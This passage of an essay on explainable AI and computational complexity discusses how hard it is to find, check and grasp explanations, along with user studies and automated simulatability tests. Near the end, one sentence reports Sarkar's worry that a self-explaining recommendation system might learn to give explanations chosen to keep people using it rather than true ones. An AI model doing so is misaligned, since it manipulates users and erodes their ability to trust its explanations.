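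Sarkar (2022), in *Is explainable AI a race against model complexity?*, gives similar figures for training data. ImageNet contains 14 million labelled images, and one person would need over 40 years to check the labels at 30 seconds each. A thousand people would need nearly four years to read the text that OpenAI used to train its language model GPT-3. The work in both tasks only doubles when the data doubles, so both are easy by the standards of complexity theory. But people miss things in data sets of this size. ImageNet included racist and other abusive labels for years, and researchers built thousands of models with them before anyone looked into the problem.

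Aaronson compares the gaps that interest complexity theorists to the difference between reading a 400-page book and reading every possible book of that length. Someone with only an afternoon may not have time to finish even one such book.

### When is a rough answer enough?

A refused loan applicant may not mind whether the change that gets her the loan is the smallest possible. Suppose the bank has approved another application that differs from hers in 30 items, so that changing all 30 would get her the loan. A program can undo these changes one at a time, leaving a change undone only if the model still approves the application, until undoing any single remaining change would lead to a refusal. This takes at most 465 runs of the model. The remaining changes may not be the fewest possible, but one more run can confirm that they would get her the loan.

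The problem is much harder if nobody knows of an approved application, because finding any change at all is then as hard as finding out whether some setting of the switches turns on a lamp. Even the loosest approximation is therefore intractable if P ≠ NP. Bassan and colleagues proved that approximation is also hard for certain explanations of single decisions, but the results for small circuits do not rule out a fast method that stays within twice the smallest size. Whether accepting a rough answer avoids the difficulty therefore depends on the query.

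Another kind of rough answer describes a simpler model in place of the network. LIME, a popular explanation method, fits a weighted sum to a network's behaviour near one input and uses it to identify the features that mattered most. Critics call such explanations rationalisations, because the weighted sum works differently from the network and sometimes gives a different answer. Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, replies that scientists learn a great deal from idealised models that misrepresent their subjects, and that LIME's models can be useful in the same way.

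The formula for small swings of a pendulum supports Fleisher's view, since it is useful despite being slightly wrong. But physicists know when it stops being accurate. A loan officer who uses LIME usually does not know where its simple model stops matching the network, and finding out can be hard. For instance, if the simple model predicts a refusal for every application in some region, confirming this means checking that the network refuses them all, which is a coNP question. Random samples could still show that the simple model is usually right. That may be enough for understanding, though not for someone who needs a guarantee.

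### Finding, checking and grasping

Many hardness results are about finding an explanation, which is often harder than checking one. Aaronson suggests that if P equalled NP, it would be as though anyone who could appreciate a great symphony could also compose one. Most music lovers cannot compose, and many mathematicians understand proofs they could never have found. Similarly, a person who wants to understand a decision can usually use an explanation that somebody else found.

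She also has to be able to grasp the explanation, and complexity classes do not measure whether she can. The examples below are for multilayer networks unless otherwise noted.

| Explanation | Finding it | Checking it | Grasping it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two factors that show why a thousand-digit number is not prime | no fast method known | one multiplication | easy |
| A change to at most k facts that reverses a decision | NP-complete | one run | easy if k is small |
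| A sufficient reason with at most k facts | Σ₂ᵖ-complete | coNP-complete | easy if k is small |
| A small circuit that gives the network's output for one input | NP-complete | one run | hard if nobody knows what its neurons represent |
| A complete record of a climate simulation | one run | a second run | too long for anyone |

An applicant may be able to grasp a sufficient reason that she cannot check. If a trustworthy verifier reports that her age and income alone guaranteed the refusal, she can conclude that paying off a debt would not have helped. She reasons from the explanation just as she would if she had checked it herself, and relies on the verifier only for her confidence that it is true.

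An explanation that nobody can find is useless, but people sometimes get explanations without searching for them. The designers of a multiplication circuit knew how it worked before it existed, and the Alignment Research Center hopes to record a network's structure as it develops during training.

The climate record has the opposite problem, since a computer can produce it easily but nobody could take it in. Sarkar thinks this problem will get worse as models grow. People can absorb only a limited amount of information, so an explanation of a larger model has to leave out a larger share of what happened. A larger model does have more details to leave out, but it does not always need a longer explanation. One sentence can describe a lamp that is on when an odd number of its switches are up, whether it has ten switches or a billion. Sarkar also mentions the lottery ticket hypothesis, that a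 large network is likely to contain a much smaller one that could match its performance if trained alone. If so, there may be much less to explain in a network than its size suggests.

### What people can follow

Experiments suggest that people have difficulty long before complexity theory would predict it. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) recruited 3,800 people online for four experiments on predicting New York apartment prices with the help of a weighted sum. Some participants had a model with two features, the number of bathrooms and the floor area, and others had one with eight. Some saw the weights, such as $350,000 per bathroom, while others saw only the prediction. Every version gave the same prediction for a given apartment, so the groups differed only in how the researchers presented the model.

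In the first experiment, with 1,250 people, those who saw the weights of the two-feature model were the best at guessing what it would predict. Those who saw all eight weights were the worst, behind even people who saw no weights, although the researchers had not planned this last comparison.

Being able to predict the model more accurately did not help participants use it. On ordinary apartments, those who saw the two weights followed the model no more closely than those who had the eight-feature model without its weights. On average, all participants would have done better by copying the model's prediction. The study also included an artificial apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, which the model priced much too high. Participants who could see the weights corrected this mistake less than the others did.

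A second experiment, with 750 people and lower prices, had similar results. In the third, 1,000 people estimated every price before they saw the model, and the weights no longer made them worse at correcting the mistake. The 800 people in the fourth gave no estimates before seeing the model, and the effect came back, but it essentially disappeared among those who saw a message pointing out the apartment's unusual layout. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think the visible weights had distracted people from the apartment itself.

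A computer needs only eight multiplications to apply the larger model, so computational complexity cannot explain why people had trouble with it. Visible weights can still be useful. The researchers chose the apartment with three bathrooms because they could see from the weights that the model would overvalue it. The participants were laypeople with a few minutes for the task, and an expert with more time might have noticed the same thing.

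Other researchers have varied the explanation instead of the model. *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019) reports an experiment in which people received short lists of if-then rules about which foods or medicines suited various aliens. The rules were about aliens so that nobody could rely on what they already knew. The researchers recruited 900 people online and analysed the answers of 367, mainly those who had done well enough on practice questions.

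The experiment on length used lists of two to ten rules. Each extra rule added about one second to the time people took to answer correctly, and each newly defined concept added about six. Neither had a significant effect on accuracy. An earlier study, *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (2018), likewise found that more complicated explanations increased response times but had much less effect on accuracy. Within this range, complexity mainly slows people down. These results don't justify extrapolating from ten rules to a million, especially since Lage and colleagues excluded people who struggled with the practice questions.

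Participants found it harder to say whether a recommendation would still be right if one fact changed than to make a recommendation. Answering the what-if question took them 9 to 21 seconds longer, depending on the experiment, and they made more mistakes. The question tests one of the abilities that Beisbart thinks people lack with large simulations. A computer only has to apply the rules a second time to answer it.

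More surprisingly, people also took longer to check a recommendation than to produce one, by between 4 and 16 seconds on average. One would expect the reverse with a Sudoku puzzle. But the two tasks were not quite equivalent, because participants checking a meal had to work out which food group each ingredient belonged to, whereas those producing a recommendation could apparently just choose the groups.

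Named concepts did not help either. People were 8 to 13 seconds faster when a rule spelled out a condition in full than when it used a name defined elsewhere in the list. Programmers name parts of a program to make it easier to read, but a name saves effort only once the reader knows it. Lage and colleagues mention the string CIAFBINSA, whose nine letters are easy to remember as three items, CIA, FBI and NSA, if the reader knows the agencies. We therefore can't tell how hard an explanation is for a particular reader from the number of bits in it.

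An explanation can also be more accurate without being more helpful. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) reports an experiment in which people had to predict a model's answers using artificial explanations that highlighted part of the input, sometimes the wrong part. More correct explanations did not necessarily lead to better predictions. The researchers warn that prediction is only one part of understanding, because a participant could learn which shape goes with which answer without grasping the model's rule. Likewise, a verifier's guarantee may be valuable to an auditor without changing what a reader can predict.

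### Questions that the formal queries leave out

Sarkar imagines a mother who asks her son why he ate his brother's dessert. "Because I was hungry" may be true, but she wants to know why he took his brother's share instead of leaving it. He satisfies her by saying that his brother had stolen a sausage from him. Whether a reply answers her question depends on the comparison she has in mind.

A sufficient reason is only one way to make "why?" precise. An applicant may want to know why the bank refused her and accepted her neighbour. The smallest sufficient reason for her refusal could include facts that are also true of the neighbour, so it might not tell her what made the difference. The hardness of finding it matters to her only if it is the answer she wants. But the question she wants answered may be no easier. Barceló and colleagues and Adolfi and colleagues tried many ways of making such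 questions precise, and found nearly all of them intractable for multilayer networks.

Greif argues in *Models, Algorithms, and the Subjects of Transparency* that whether people find a model intelligible depends more on underdetermination than on tractability. Computers can model almost anything with the same few basic operations, so the operations do not determine what a model represents. Greif compares them to the letters of an alphabet, which mean nothing individually, whereas one brush stroke in a painting can depict an object. He thinks that simplifying a model may make its inner workings clear without revealing how they relate to the world. People need an interpretation from outside the computation to understand that relation, and they may not be able to get one for deep networks.

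People can interpret the climate model HadCM3 better than many networks that do far less computation, which supports Greif's view. But underdetermination alone cannot explain the difference, because it also affects HadCM3. HadCM3's programmers supplied its interpretation, whereas somebody has to find one for a trained network, and complexity may make that search hard. Greif accepts that complexity and underdetermination often interact in practice.

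Stein and Raidl raise a different doubt in a footnote. They say it is unclear whether computational complexity or Kolmogorov complexity is suited to studying how networks learn, because these concepts were developed for Turing machines. Their doubt does not extend to explanations of single predictions. Even for training, their reason is not strong, since training runs on ordinary computers, which a Turing machine can imitate.

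A better reason is that researchers cannot yet state many of their questions about training as computational problems. They can find out what would have happened if the examples had come in a different order by training the network again, which takes polynomial time. But they also want to know why a network that fits the errors in its data still predicts new cases well, and theorists cannot say how hard that question is until somebody specifies what would count as an answer.

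### When a machine computes the explanation

A person who cannot follow a long computation can ask a computer to explain it. This helps a lot when the explanation is just tedious to produce, but much less when producing it is intractable for computers too.

Some of the machine's answers are easy to check. Suppose an applicant has 30 yes-or-no facts on her form, and the machine finds that changing two of them would get her the loan. She can test this with one run of the bank's model, so she can delegate the search without having to trust the machine. But if the machine's answer is that no change to ten or fewer facts would work, she would need about 53 million runs to check this by trial. The machine could supply a proof instead, but unless NP = coNP, some claims of this kind have no short proof, so she may have to trust the answer.

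Even a correct answer does not automatically give her understanding. She understands something about the decision if she can reason from the answer to other cases, but if she has to go back to the machine with every new question, she is in much the same position as a climate scientist who can only rerun the model.

Researchers often test whether explanations help by measuring simulatability, which is how well someone can predict a model's outputs when given explanations. Because experiments with people are slow, researchers now often use another model in place of the person. The method in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) trains one model with explanations and another without them. If the first predicts 80% of the outputs correctly and the second 70%, the explanations score ten percentage points. The paper justifies this method by citing evidence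 that simulatability is correlated with how useful people find explanations.

However, *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that language models can bypass the explanations they are given. If a model does this and still predicts well, its accuracy is not evidence of the explanation's quality. Comparing it with a model that has no explanation should reduce this problem, because a shortcut would tend to raise both scores, but the comparison would not show that a person benefits from the explanation. A computer can easily use eight weights that confused the participants in the apartment experiment. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) describes tests with both people and language models, which can show whether they benefit from the same explanations.

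Sarkar also worries that a system that explains itself, such as a recommendation system, might learn to give whatever explanations keep people using it. In that case, an answer that the user can check with a single run would be worth much more than one that sounds convincing.

### What hardness does establish

If a query is intractable for some type of model, no fast method can answer it correctly for every model of that type. That leaves open whether people can understand a particular network. To conclude that they cannot, one would also have to show that

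1. this network is one of the hard cases, and is large enough for the growth in work to matter;
2. a rough answer would not be good enough;
3. nobody can get the answer in another way, for example from a record of how the network developed;
4. nobody can understand the network without the answer.

The theorems do not establish any of these. The fourth is false for the multiplication circuit, and for most networks it is unclear which answers someone would need in order to understand them.

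Hardness does limit what a system's operator can promise to explain in every case. Suppose a regulator required banks to give every refused applicant the smallest set of facts that guaranteed the refusal. A bank that used a single unit could always comply, because it would only have to sort the features by importance. A bank that used a large multilayer network could not promise to comply in every case unless it restricted the kinds of network it used. It might still explain most of its refusals well enough for the applicants to understand them.
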